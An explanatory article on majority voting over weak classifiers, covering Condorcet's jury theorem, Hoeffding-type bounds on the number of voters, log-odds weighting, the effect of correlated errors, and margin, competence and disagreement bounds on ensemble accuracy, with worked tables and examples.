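# Majority voting over weak classifiers: how slight accuracy becomes near-perfect, and the margin bounds behind it

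## Classifiers, votes and what it means to be right

A majority vote over weak classifiers is a machine-learning method for getting accurate predictions from inaccurate rules. A weak classifier sorts cases into classes only a little more accurately than a coin toss. The vote returns the most common answer among many such classifiers on the same case. Under the right conditions, a vote over classifiers that are each correct 51% of the time is almost always correct. Under other conditions, it is no more accurate than its members and can be less accurate. Two standard families of learning algorithms, bagging and boosting, end in such a vote. Bagging runs one learning algorithm on many random resamples of the data. Boosting builds classifiers one after another and concentrates each new one on the cases that the vote so far gets wrong.

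### Two classes and many rough rules

The simplest setting has two classes. Robert Schapire (2002), in *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning*, illustrates it with a spam filter. Each email is a point x, and its true label y is +1 if the email is spam and −1 if it is not. A classifier h is a rule that assigns +1 or −1 to every point. One very rough rule is to predict spam whenever the phrase "buy now" occurs and ordinary mail otherwise. It misses a lot of spam but does better than guessing. Schapire's case for voting starts from the observation that people can find many rules like this far more easily than one highly accurate rule. Classifiers that vote are called base classifiers, or voters.

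A classifier's error is the share of points it labels wrongly, and its accuracy is the share it labels correctly. Its edge, written γ, is its accuracy minus one half, so an accuracy of 0.51 gives an edge of 0.01, and a fair coin has an edge of zero. A classifier with a negative edge is as useful as one with a positive edge of the same size, because reversing all its answers reverses the sign of its edge.

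Writing the labels as +1 and −1 is convenient because the product y·h(x) equals +1 when the classifier is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average over the points is the accuracy minus the error, which is 2γ. Some theorists take this average as their basic quantity. For example, Da Cunha, Larsen and Zou (2026) call it γ in *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners*, so their γ is twice the edge as defined here.

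### The vote as a table

A plain vote adds up the predictions of all voters on a point and predicts the sign of the total. A weighted vote first gives each voter a non-negative weight, with all the weights adding up to one, and computes

f(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + w_T h_T(x)

for T voters. It then predicts +1 if f(x) is positive and −1 if it is negative. The plain vote is the case in which every weight is 1/T.

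Everything that matters about a vote on a given set of points fits in a table showing which voters label which points correctly. The table below covers five voters, A to E, and five points. A 1 means the voter labels the point correctly, and a 0 means it does not.

| Voter | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
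| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Correct-vote share | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Margin | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.28 |

Each row average is one voter's accuracy. Each column average is one point's correct-vote share, the fraction of voters that label it correctly. The row averages and column averages have the same mean, 0.64, because they come from the same 25 entries. The majority vote's accuracy depends only on the column averages, because the vote gets a point right when that point's correct-vote share is above one half. This happens on four of the five points, so the majority vote's accuracy is 80%, which is higher than the average voter's 64% but the same as voter A's.

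The margin of a point is the weight of the correct votes minus the weight of the wrong ones. If the correct votes have share s, the wrong votes have share 1 − s, so the margin is s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1. For x₁, four voters in five are right, so the margin is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The margin ranges from −1, when every voter is wrong, to +1, when every voter is right, and it is positive exactly when the vote is correct. It also equals y·f(x), the form Schapire, Freund and colleagues use to analyze voting in *Boosting the Margin* (1998), where they treat a large positive margin as a confident correct answer.

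When a voter of weight w switches from the right answer to the wrong one, the margin falls by 2w. Overturning a correct vote with margin θ therefore requires voters with a combined weight of more than θ/2 to switch. Each voter in the table has weight 0.2, so the majority gets x₃ wrong after one switch and x₁ wrong after two.

Changing the weights can change the outcome even if the voters stay the same. Suppose A has weight 0.3, B has 0.25, and C, D and E have 0.15 each. Only A and B vote correctly on x₅, and their weights add up to 0.55, so the vote now gets x₅ right with a margin of 0.1. The correct votes on the other four points have total weights of 0.85, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.6. The weighted vote therefore labels all five points correctly, although four of the five voters are each wrong on two of them.

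The margin distribution gives, for each value θ, the fraction of points with a margin of at most θ. In the plain vote above, that fraction is 0.2 at θ = 0, 0.6 at θ = 0.2 and 1 at θ = 0.6. The value at θ = 0 is the vote's error rate, if ties count as mistakes. Two votes with the same error rate can still have quite different margin distributions, since one may classify most points correctly by narrow margins and the other by wide ones.

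### Old examples and new ones

The weights in the last example look impressive only because whoever chose them already knew the right answers. They might misclassify a sixth point. Learning theory therefore distinguishes the training error, which is the error rate on the examples used to build the classifier, from the generalisation error, which is the probability of a mistake on a new example from the same source.

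Examples come from "the same source" when each one, old or new, is drawn independently from the same fixed probability distribution over pairs of a point and its label. The learner does not know this distribution. The voters need not be independent, though, because a learning algorithm usually builds them all from the same training examples, and they may well make their mistakes on the same points.

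Nobody can observe the generalisation error directly, so experimenters estimate it with the test error, the fraction of mistakes on examples kept out of training. In one experiment on a dataset of letters, Schapire and colleagues found a test error of 13.8% for a single decision tree (a classifier that applies a sequence of tests to a point's features) and 6.6% for a vote over 1,000 trees produced by bagging. Theorists look for a generalisation bound, a proved upper limit on the generalisation error in terms of quantities measurable on the training data.

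Because training points and later points come from the same source, a kind of point that almost never appears in training will almost never appear later, so errors on it add almost nothing to the overall error rate. If the source changes after training, this reasoning fails, and so does any bound that depends on it.

### Decision stumps and the richness of a class

The standard example of a weak classifier is the decision stump, which compares one feature with one threshold. If the points are people and the features are height and weight, a stump might predict +1 for everyone taller than 180 centimetres and −1 for everyone else, or the reverse. Stumps are quick to find because the learner only has to sort the training examples along each feature, try a threshold in every gap between neighbours, and keep the best. They served as base classifiers in the first experiments with AdaBoost, the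 best-known boosting algorithm, and remain a common choice.

The usual measure of how flexibly a class of classifiers can fit data is its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number d for which the classifiers can label some set of d points in every possible way. Stumps on a single feature have VC dimension 2. Two different points on a line have four possible labellings, and a threshold with a suitable choice of sides produces each of them. With three points, no single threshold gives +1 to the outer two and −1 to the middle one. The VC dimension grows only like the logarithm of the number of features, so squaring that number roughly doubles it.

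A low VC dimension is reassuring because a class that can produce every labelling of the training points can also fit pure noise, so a perfect fit from such a class is not evidence that it will generalise. But a vote over stumps can produce labellings that no single stump can. Suppose three points lie at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line, with labels +1, −1 and +1. The first stump predicts +1 below 1.5 and −1 above. The second predicts +1 above 2.5 and −1 below. The third has its threshold to the left of all the points and predicts +1 everywhere. Each stump is right on two of the three points, and two of the three stumps are right on each point, so the plain vote makes no mistakes. The class of votes is therefore richer than the class of stumps, and any account of the generalisation error has to allow for this.

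Votes over stumps have limits too. Mehryar Mohri's lecture slides, *Foundations of Machine Learning*, note that stumps do not always beat chance and give the XOR pattern as an example. In this pattern, four points sit at the corners of a square, with the two ends of one diagonal labeled +1 and the two ends of the other labeled −1. Any stump on the horizontal or vertical feature gets exactly two corners right. No weighted vote over these stumps can get all four right, because each stump's predictions have the same sum on both diagonals, and so does f. A correct vote would need a positive sum on one diagonal and a negative sum on the other.

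### The question of Kearns and Valiant

A weak classifier is a single rule, and a weak learner is a procedure that produces such rules. The procedure must find a classifier with an edge of at least γ under any weighting of the examples, even one that puts all the weight on the hard cases. A strong learner can reach any accuracy short of perfection, given enough examples.

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant developed the idea of weak learning in *Learning Boolean Formulae or Finite Automata Is as Hard as Factoring* (1988). They used it mainly to show that no efficient algorithm can learn certain classes of rules, and such a result is strongest if it rules out even a slight advantage over guessing. The journal version, *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), shows that an efficient weak learner for Boolean formulae could be used to break the RSA cryptosystem.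 Their definition lets the advantage shrink as the problem grows, but no faster than one over some polynomial in the problem's size.

The definition left open whether an efficient algorithm that reaches any desired accuracy must exist whenever an efficient algorithm can always do slightly better than guessing. Kearns named this the Hypothesis Boosting Problem in a class project of December 1988, *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*.

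Running the weak learner many times on fresh examples from the same source and taking a majority vote can fail, as Kearns shows with a small case. Points have five yes-or-no features, and a point is positive exactly when the first feature is "yes". Every positive example has a single "no" among the other four features. It is in the second feature for 51% of them, the third for 24%, the fourth for 24% and the fifth for 1%. The learner starts from the rule that all five features must be "yes". It drops a feature whenever a positive example has "no" there, and it stops as soon as its rule accepts noticeably more than half of the positives. In a typical run, the first positive example has its "no" in the second feature. The learner drops that feature, and because the rule now accepts 51% of the positives, it stops. It makes no mistakes on negative examples, so it has met the requirement. But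 at least 99 runs in 100 leave the fifth feature in the rule, so the vote keeps rejecting the rarest kind of positive example no matter how many runs it includes.

There was other evidence for a negative answer. Kearns and Valiant had shown that if all points are equally likely, an efficient algorithm can learn monotone Boolean functions weakly but not strongly. (In a monotone function, changing an input from "no" to "yes" never changes the output from "yes" to "no".) So weak learning under one fixed distribution does not guarantee strong learning under that distribution.

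Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, nevertheless answered yes. His construction reruns the weak learner on altered distributions of the examples and combines the results by majority votes. He pointed out that, to prove a class of rules learnable to any accuracy, it would now be enough to find an algorithm that is correct on only 51% of the points, provided it does so for every distribution.

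## Votes that err independently

The oldest result on majority votes dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet studied how likely a jury is to reach the right verdict by majority. His result, now called Condorcet's jury theorem, applies to classifiers as well as jurors. It assumes that, on every point, each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half. It also assumes that the voters err independently, so learning that some of them are right on a point does not change the chances that the others are right. Under these assumptions, the accuracy of a majority vote among an odd number of voters rises as voters are added and tends to 1.

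### From three voters to many

A majority of three is right when all three voters are right, which has probability p³, or when exactly two are. A particular pair is right while the third voter is wrong with probability p²(1 − p), and there are three such pairs. The majority accuracy is therefore

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

At p = 0.6 this gives 1.08 − 0.432 = 0.648, and at p = 0.51 it gives 0.515. With p = ½ + γ, the formula becomes ½ + 1.5γ − 2γ³, so a vote of three increases a small edge γ by about half.

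To show that the accuracy keeps rising, Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, add two voters at a time to an odd group of n = 2m + 1. The newcomers matter only if a single vote separates the two sides. If the correct side is one vote behind, it wins when both newcomers are right, which has probability p². If it is one vote ahead, it loses when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². Weighing these two cases by how often they arise gives the net gain in accuracy:

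C(n, m) · p^(m+1) · (1 − p)^(m+1) · (2p − 1),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m voters out of n. Every factor is positive when p is above one half. At p = 0.6, going from one voter to three adds 0.048, and going from three to five adds another 0.035. The last factor equals 2γ, so if p is below one half, each extra pair lowers the accuracy. At p = 0.4, three voters are right 35.2% of the time and 101 voters only about 2% of the time.

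The growth is slow when the edge is small, as the majority accuracies below show.

| Number of voters | Each voter right with probability 0.51 | Each voter right with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.515 | 0.648 |
| 11 | 0.527 | 0.753 |
| 101 | 0.580 | 0.979 |
| 1,001 | 0.737 | above 0.9999 |
| 10,001 | 0.977 | above 0.9999 |

### How many voters a given accuracy takes

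Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality in 1963 that turns this growth into a simple rule. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* has the general form. Let X₁, …, X_T be independent random quantities, with each Xᵢ always between aᵢ and bᵢ, and let S be their sum and E[S] its mean. For any t > 0,

P(S − E[S] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²).

A sum of many independent bounded quantities is rarely far from its mean, because their deviations mostly cancel. The proof bounds the mean of e^(s(S − E[S])) for a positive number s. This exponential is a product with one factor for each quantity, and because the quantities are independent, its mean is the product of the factors' means. This is the only step that uses independence. Hoeffding showed that each factor's mean is at most exp(s²(bᵢ − aᵢ)²/8), and the best choice of s gives the inequality.

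For a vote, let Xᵢ be 1 if voter i is wrong and 0 if it is right. The expected number of wrong votes is then T(½ − γ). The majority fails only if at least T/2 votes are wrong, which is γT more than expected. Putting t = γT into the inequality, with each range equal to 1, gives

P(the majority is wrong) ≤ exp(−2γ²T).

Cesa-Bianchi (2024), in *Boosting and ensemble methods*, derives the same bound and shows that the voters need not be equally accurate, since their average edge can take the place of γ. Setting the right-hand side equal to a target error δ and solving for T gives the number of voters that is sure to be enough:

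T = ln(1/δ) / (2γ²).

Halving the edge quadruples the number of voters needed, whereas reducing the target error from 1% to 0.01% only doubles it. For voters with accuracy 0.51 and a target of 99%, the rule gives ln(100)/0.0002, or about 23,000 voters, but by exact calculation roughly 13,500 are enough. The relative gap narrows for stricter targets. For an error of one in a million, the rule gives about 69,000 voters, and about 56,000 are enough.

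The exponent can hardly be improved when edges are small. Berend and Kontorovich (2015) show in *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier* that in a large vote each additional voter multiplies the error by about 2√(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.51 this factor agrees with exp(−2γ²) to seven decimal places. Shteingart and colleagues also give a cruder proof using Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance of the sum. That proof requires about 250,000 voters to reach 99%, but it assumes only that no two voters have correlated errors.

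### Weights for voters of unequal skill

When voters differ in accuracy, Condorcet's theorem can fail, and adding voters can make a plain majority vote less accurate, as Karge (2026) notes in *Bridging Dependence*. Suppose one voter has accuracy 0.9 and two others have 0.6. The majority is right if the strong voter and at least one of the others are right, or if the strong voter is wrong and both others are right. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.792, which is lower than the strong voter's own accuracy of 0.9.

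The best weights follow from comparing two probabilities. Assume that both labels are equally likely beforehand and that the votes are independent once the true label is fixed. Let A be the set of voters who choose +1 on some point and B the set who choose −1. If the true label is +1, the voters in A are right and those in B are wrong, so the probability of this pattern is the product of pᵢ over A times the product of 1 − pᵢ over B. If the true label is −1, the two roles swap. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the product of the odds pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over A, divided by the same product over B. The label +1 is more likely if this ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the best prediction is +1 exactly when the voters in A have more total weight than those in B, with weights

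wᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)).

This rule chooses the more probable label for every possible pattern of votes, so no other way of combining the votes has a lower error. Nitzan and Paroush stated it for committees in 1982, and Berend and Kontorovich trace it back to Neyman and Pearson's 1933 work on hypothesis testing. If all the voters are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the plain majority vote is optimal.

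A voter with accuracy 0.51 gets weight 0.04, one with 0.6 gets 0.41 and one with 0.9 gets 2.20. In the example above, the two weaker voters together cannot overrule the strong one, so the weighted vote has the strong voter's accuracy of 0.9. It takes six agreeing voters of accuracy 0.6 to outweigh it. When the edge γ is small, the weight is close to 4γ. An accuracy below one half gives a negative weight, which reverses that voter's answers.

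Berend and Kontorovich bound the error of this rule using what they call the committee potential, Φ = Σγᵢwᵢ, where γᵢ is voter i's edge and wᵢ is its weight. The error is at most exp(−Φ/2), and the error can be small only if Φ is large. With T voters of equal small edge γ, Φ is about 4γ²T, so the bound becomes the familiar exp(−2γ²T). They used an inequality due to Kearns and Saul because Hoeffding's inequality is too loose for the weighted votes. As one voter becomes almost perfect, Hoeffding's bound stays near 0.6 while the true error goes to zero.

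### When the skills are only estimates

This assumes that we know the accuracies. Suppose instead that each voter has answered m test questions and got k of them right. Using k/m in place of pᵢ breaks down when m is small, since a voter who got three out of three right would get infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich therefore also study a more cautious rule, which weights each voter by k/m − ½.

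The cautious rule can need far more voters than a plain vote. With a single test question, a voter's weight is either +½ or −½, so its weighted vote helps the correct label when the test answer and the vote are both right or both wrong. For a voter with edge γ, this happens with probability (½ + γ)² + (½ − γ)² = ½ + 2γ². An edge of 0.01 therefore shrinks to 0.0002, and the weighted vote needs 2,500 times as many voters for the same guarantee. If all the edges are already known to be positive, a plain vote is far better than weights based on one test question.

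Berend and Kontorovich prove that the best weight for a voter with k right answers out of m is ln((k + 1)/(m − k + 1)) when there is reason to treat every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test. A voter with three right answers out of three then gets a weight of ln 4, the same as a voter with a known accuracy of 0.8. In simulations with five voters whose accuracies came from this distribution, the rule had a lower error than the other two at every record length. The log-odds weights based on k/m needed about 60 test questions per voter to overtake the cautious rule.

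### What independence means for fixed classifiers

Condorcet's theorem treats each vote as a toss of a biased coin. A trained classifier is usually a fixed rule that is either right or wrong on a given point, so only the choice of the point is random. Independence then means that, for any group of voters, the share of points on which all of them are wrong equals the product of their error rates. If two independent voters are each wrong on 40% of the points, they are both wrong on 16% of them.

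The voters in a large vote cannot err exactly independently on a finite training set, and independence is usually a poor approximation there. If T voters err independently, and each is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, each of the 2^T patterns of right and wrong answers must occur on at least one point. Twenty such voters already need more than a million points, and the rule above requires thousands of voters when the edge is 0.01.

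Votes usually fail to be independent because the voters have causes in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), jurors who never speak to each other still tend to err together if they have seen the same misleading evidence. Similarly, the same unrepresentative examples can mislead all the classifiers that learn from them. Bagging reduces this dependence only partly, because each resample of a large training set contains about 63% of the examples, so any two resamples share about 40% of the original examples. Even training every classifier on entirely fresh examples may not help, as Kearns's small case shows.

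Shared causes of error can remove most of the gain from voting. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) uses three classifiers to label the speakers in city council meetings, with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 94.3% of the time. But all three run on the same multimodal language model, with different inputs, and their vote was right 87.7% of the time, one percentage point more than the best of them.

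### Points where most voters are wrong

Votes can be independent on each point but not over the whole set. Suppose someone runs a learning procedure with some randomness, such as the resampling in bagging, many times on the same training data. On any one point, the resulting votes are independent, and each is right with a probability p that depends on the point. Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, call the probability of a wrong vote on a given point the point-wise error rate. Condorcet's theorem applies to each point with its own p, so as votes are added, the majority becomes almost certain to be right where p is above one half and almost certain to be wrong where it is below.

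Suppose a spam filter is trained in this way, half of all email is spam, and each voter is right with probability 0.9 on any spam message and 0.3 on any ordinary one, for an average accuracy of 0.6. Three voters are right on 97.2% of the spam and 21.6% of the ordinary mail, an average of 59.4%, which is lower than a single voter's. Eleven voters average about 54%, and the average falls towards 50% as more are added. Applying Condorcet's theorem to the average accuracy of 0.6 would give 75% for eleven voters. The errors are correlated over the whole mailbox, since two voters are both wrong on 25% of messages, where independence would give 16%.

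Zhu (2013), in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, gives a minimum requirement for two equally common classes. The voters must on average label at least half of the positive cases correctly and mislabel at most half of the negative ones. This filter fails the second condition because its voters mislabel 70% of the ordinary mail.

Voting still helps if the hard points are rare enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theorem in which the voters' accuracy varies from case to case, but is ½ + ε at least as often as ½ − ε, for every positive ε. The majority's accuracy then rises with the number of voters, as in Condorcet's theorem, but its limit is the share of cases on which the voters do better than chance, plus half the share on which they match chance. If the voters are right with probability 0.7 on 60% of the points and 0.3 on the other 40%,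 a single voter has an accuracy of 0.54, and the majority's accuracy never exceeds 0.6, however many voters there are.

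## Average accuracy and the share of points the majority gets right

If voters have an average accuracy of 0.6, their majority vote can be almost always right, when they err independently, or right about half of the time, as with the spam filter above. The average accuracy determines the total number of correct votes, but the majority's accuracy also depends on how those votes are distributed across the points.

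### Eighteen correct votes on ten points

Suppose three voters are each right on six of ten points, which makes 18 correct votes. The majority needs only two correct votes to get a point right, so a third doesn't change the result. The majority can therefore be right on at most nine points, which happens when nine points get two correct votes each and the tenth gets none.

| Voter | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | x₇ | x₈ | x₉ | x₁₀ |
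|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct votes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The worst arrangement has three correct votes on each of four points and one on each of the other six, so the majority is right on only four points.

| Voter | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | x₇ | x₈ | x₉ | x₁₀ |
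|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct votes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues listed all 28 ways of distributing the votes, treating the voters as interchangeable. In 12 of them the majority is more accurate than the 0.648 that three independent voters would reach. In 11 its accuracy is exactly 0.6, and in the remaining five it is less accurate than a single voter. With 100 points there are 36,151 ways, and in 31% of them the majority is less accurate than a single voter. These counts can't predict how often voting helps in practice, because nobody knows how often each arrangement occurs among real classifiers.

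How often each pair of voters is right or wrong together does not determine the majority's accuracy either. In three of the 28 arrangements, every pair is right together on four points and wrong together on two, yet the majority accuracies are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The wasteful table above is the arrangement with accuracy 0.4. In the one with accuracy 0.8, all the voters are right on two points, all are wrong on two others, and exactly two are right on each of the remaining six.

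### Any number of voters

Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003), in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, call the two extremes the pattern of success and the pattern of failure, and derive limits for larger groups of voters. The same counting argument gives them. Let T be an odd number of voters with average accuracy ½ + γ. In the pattern of success, the majority wins each point with the smallest possible number of correct votes, (T + 1)/2. The total supply of correct votes is enough for a share of the points equal to

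(1 + 2γ) · T/(T + 1),

or for all of them if this exceeds 1. With an edge of 0.01, 51 voters are already enough for the majority to be right everywhere.

In the pattern of failure, every voter is right on the points that the majority wins, and (T − 1)/2 voters, one short of a majority, are right on all the others. The majority's accuracy is then

(1 + 2γT)/(T + 1),

which approaches 2γ as T grows. The table shows the resulting ranges.

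| Average accuracy of the voters | Lowest majority accuracy, three voters | Highest, three voters | Lowest, very many voters | Highest, very many voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.265 | 0.765 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

Voters with an average accuracy of about 51% can form a majority vote that is right only 2% of the time. For example, on 100 points, all the voters could be right on the same two points, and slightly fewer than half could be right on each of the other 98. Their average accuracy would be just under 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. If instead 51% of the voters are right on each point, the average is about the same, but the majority vote is always right.

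### The factor-two bound

The lower limit has a short general proof that also covers weighted votes. For each point, let W be its point-wise error rate, which is the total weight of the voters that are wrong on it. The margin is then 1 − 2W. Averaging W over all points gives the average error of the voters. This is also the error of the randomised (Gibbs) classifier, which picks one voter at random for each prediction, with probabilities equal to the weights.

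The vote can be wrong only where W is at least one half. If such points make up a share q of all points, they alone contribute at least q/2 to the average of W, so q is at most twice that average. This is a case of Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative has a probability of at most m/a of reaching a, if its mean is m. Hence

error of the vote ≤ P(W ≥ ½) ≤ 2 × average error of the voters.

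Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, credit this factor-two bound to Langford and Shawe-Taylor (2002), while Kim and colleagues trace it to a 1998 paper by McAllester. Its main use is in PAC-Bayesian theory, a branch of learning theory that proves generalisation bounds for randomised classifiers. The error of a randomised classifier is an average, which is easy to analyse, whereas the majority vote's error on a point jumps from 0 to 1 as W passes one half. A theorist can bound the randomised classifier's error and double the result to get a bound on the majority vote's error.

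No bound based on the average error alone can improve on the factor of two, as Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) show in *When are ensembles really effective?* If 50 of 101 voters are perfect and the other 51 are all wrong on the same 10% of the points, the average error is 5.05%. The 51 outvote the rest on those points, so the majority vote's error is 10%.

The bound, which is twice the voters' average error, is nearly useless for weak voters. If their average error is ½ − γ, the bound is 1 − 2γ, or 98% for voters with accuracy 0.51. It guarantees a low error for the vote only if the voters' average error is already low. Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* that the average error does not measure how much the voters' mistakes overlap, and a vote gains its accuracy from small overlap.

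### Competent votes

Theisen and colleagues looked for a condition under which a vote is at least no worse than its average member. They call a set of voters competent if, for every t between 0 and ½,

P(½ > W ≥ t) ≥ P(½ ≤ W ≤ 1 − t).

The left side is the share of points on which at least a fraction t of the voters, but fewer than half, are wrong. The right side is the share on which at least half of the voters, but no more than a fraction 1 − t, are wrong. At t = 0 the condition requires the vote to be right on at least half of the points. At t = 0.4 it requires points where 40% to just under 50% of the voters are wrong to be at least as common as points where 50% to 60% are wrong. In terms of margins, wins by at most θ must be at least as common as losses by at most θ, for every θ, with ties counted as losses.

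The pattern of success on ten points satisfies this condition, but the pattern of failure violates it at t = ⅓, because two thirds of the voters are wrong on six points and there are no narrow wins to offset them.

In *OxEnsemble*, Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025) paraphrase competence as being confidently right more often than confidently wrong. This can mislead, because the definition counts points outwards from an even split. Suppose 49% of the voters are wrong on 60 points out of 100, and all of them are wrong on the other 40. These voters are competent, although they are never confidently right and are confidently wrong on 40 points. Now suppose no voter is wrong on the 60 points and 51% are wrong on the 40. These voters are never confidently wrong, but they are not competent. Their majority vote has an error of 40%, nearly double their average error of 20.4%.

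The proof that a competent vote is no worse than its average member shows why. On a point the vote gets right, its error is 0 and the average voter's is W, so the vote gains W. On a point it gets wrong, its error is 1 and the average voter's is W, so it loses 1 − W. Competence means that, for every t, points with a gain of at least t are at least as common as points with a loss of at least t. Each point the vote gets wrong can therefore be paired with its own point that the vote gets right, with a gain at least as large as the loss, so the total gain covers the total loss. Gains and losses are both largest when the vote is nearly even, so the condition has to hold there first.

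This removes the factor of two, but it compares the vote only with the average voter. A vote that is at least as accurate as its average member can still be less accurate than its best one. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), votes among three language models beat the best of the three in only 404 of 4,060 combinations on one benchmark.

### Disagreement and improvement

To measure how much a vote gains, Theisen and colleagues define the ensemble improvement rate as the average error minus the vote's error, divided by the average error. It is 0 if the vote is no better than its average member and 1 if the vote is perfect. They relate it to the disagreement-error ratio. This is the share of points on which two randomly drawn voters give different labels, divided by the average error. For a competent set of voters and K classes, they prove that

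ratio ≥ improvement rate ≥ (2(K − 1)/K) × ratio − (3K − 4)/K.

The upper limit holds because the vote can do better than a voter only on points where the two disagree, and a random voter disagrees with the vote no more often than with another random voter. With two classes, the lower limit is the ratio minus 1. If L is the average error and D is the average disagreement, the vote's error lies between L − D and 2L − D.

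Suppose that, on average, a voter is wrong on 10% of the points and two voters disagree on 4%. The vote's error is then at least 6%, so voting cannot help much. If two voters disagree on 16% instead, the vote's error is at most 4%. The gain depends on the ratio of disagreement to average error, and when that ratio is below 1, voting can reduce the average error by at most that fraction. With ten classes, the lower limit on the gain is weaker, and it is positive only if the ratio exceeds about 1.44.

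Theisen and colleagues tested both the condition and the bounds on six kinds of data: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), film reviews (IMDB), chemical toxicity (QSAR), thyroid disease, and seven language tasks from the GLUE benchmark. They estimated W for each test example as the fraction of voters that misclassified it. Competence held on all the data, including altered and corrupted versions of the photographs, except for two GLUE tasks, MRPC and SST-2. The violation there was slight and may be noise from small test sets.

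The improvement rate also rose almost linearly with the disagreement-error ratio. The correlation was at least 0.96 in six of eight settings and about 0.8 in the other two, both on the thyroid data. The slopes differed between types of classifier on the same data, and the bounds do not explain why.

| Voters | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random-feature classifiers (linear models on random transformations of the input), with bagging | MNIST, QSAR, thyroid | Ratio and improvement peak at the size where the voters first fit their training data perfectly, then fall; the ratio ends below 1 |
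| Random forests (votes over randomised decision trees) | MNIST, QSAR, thyroid | Both rise until the trees fit their training data perfectly, then stay level |
| Five neural networks trained from different random starts | CIFAR-10 | Every group with a ratio below 1 consists of networks that fit the training data perfectly |
| Neural networks sampled by a Bayesian method, which do not fit the training data perfectly | CIFAR-10, IMDB | Ratio above 1, high improvement |
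| 25 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on each task | GLUE | Ratio below 1 and low improvement on all seven tasks |

Large models that fit their training data perfectly thus gained much less from voting. Trees don't show the decline because a tree stops growing once it makes no training errors, so allowing more leaves has no effect. Random-feature classifiers and neural networks can keep growing past that point, and in these tests their copies then disagreed less relative to their error.

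### Later work on the condition

At t = ½, competence requires that there be no ties, but an even number of equally weighted voters will usually produce some. Kim and colleagues therefore proposed semi-competence, which moves the points with W = ½ to the other side of the inequality and drops the case t = ½. Both earlier guarantees still hold if a fixed rule breaks ties, for instance by giving one voter slightly more weight.

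Kim and colleagues also found the disagreement bound too loose to be useful for the image-recognition networks they tested, where it was much larger than the average error. To tighten it, they introduced the polarisation of a set of voters, defined as the share of points with W above one half divided by the probability that two random voters are both wrong. Markov's inequality allows values up to 4, and competence lowers the limit to 2. For networks that fit their training data perfectly, the measured values were below 4/3 in all cases but one. They conjecture that the 4/3 limit holds generally for such networks if they are trained independently, but nobody had proved it when they wrote.

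A vote that is competent on the whole dataset may still be worse than its average member on a small group. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore apply the condition separately to the sick patients in each demographic group, using votes among 21 classifiers of medical images. If the condition holds, the vote detects at least as large a share of a group's sick patients as the average member does. They prove that it holds if the members err independently and each detects more than half of those patients. In their tests on two datasets, no group met the condition when the required detection rate was below one half.

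### What competence guarantees for independent voters

By the same argument, very many independent voters with accuracy 0.6 are competent. Their average error is 0.4, and two of them disagree when exactly one is right, which happens on 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the points. The vote's error is therefore at most 2 × 0.4 − 0.48 = 32%. With 101 voters, the true error is already about 2%.

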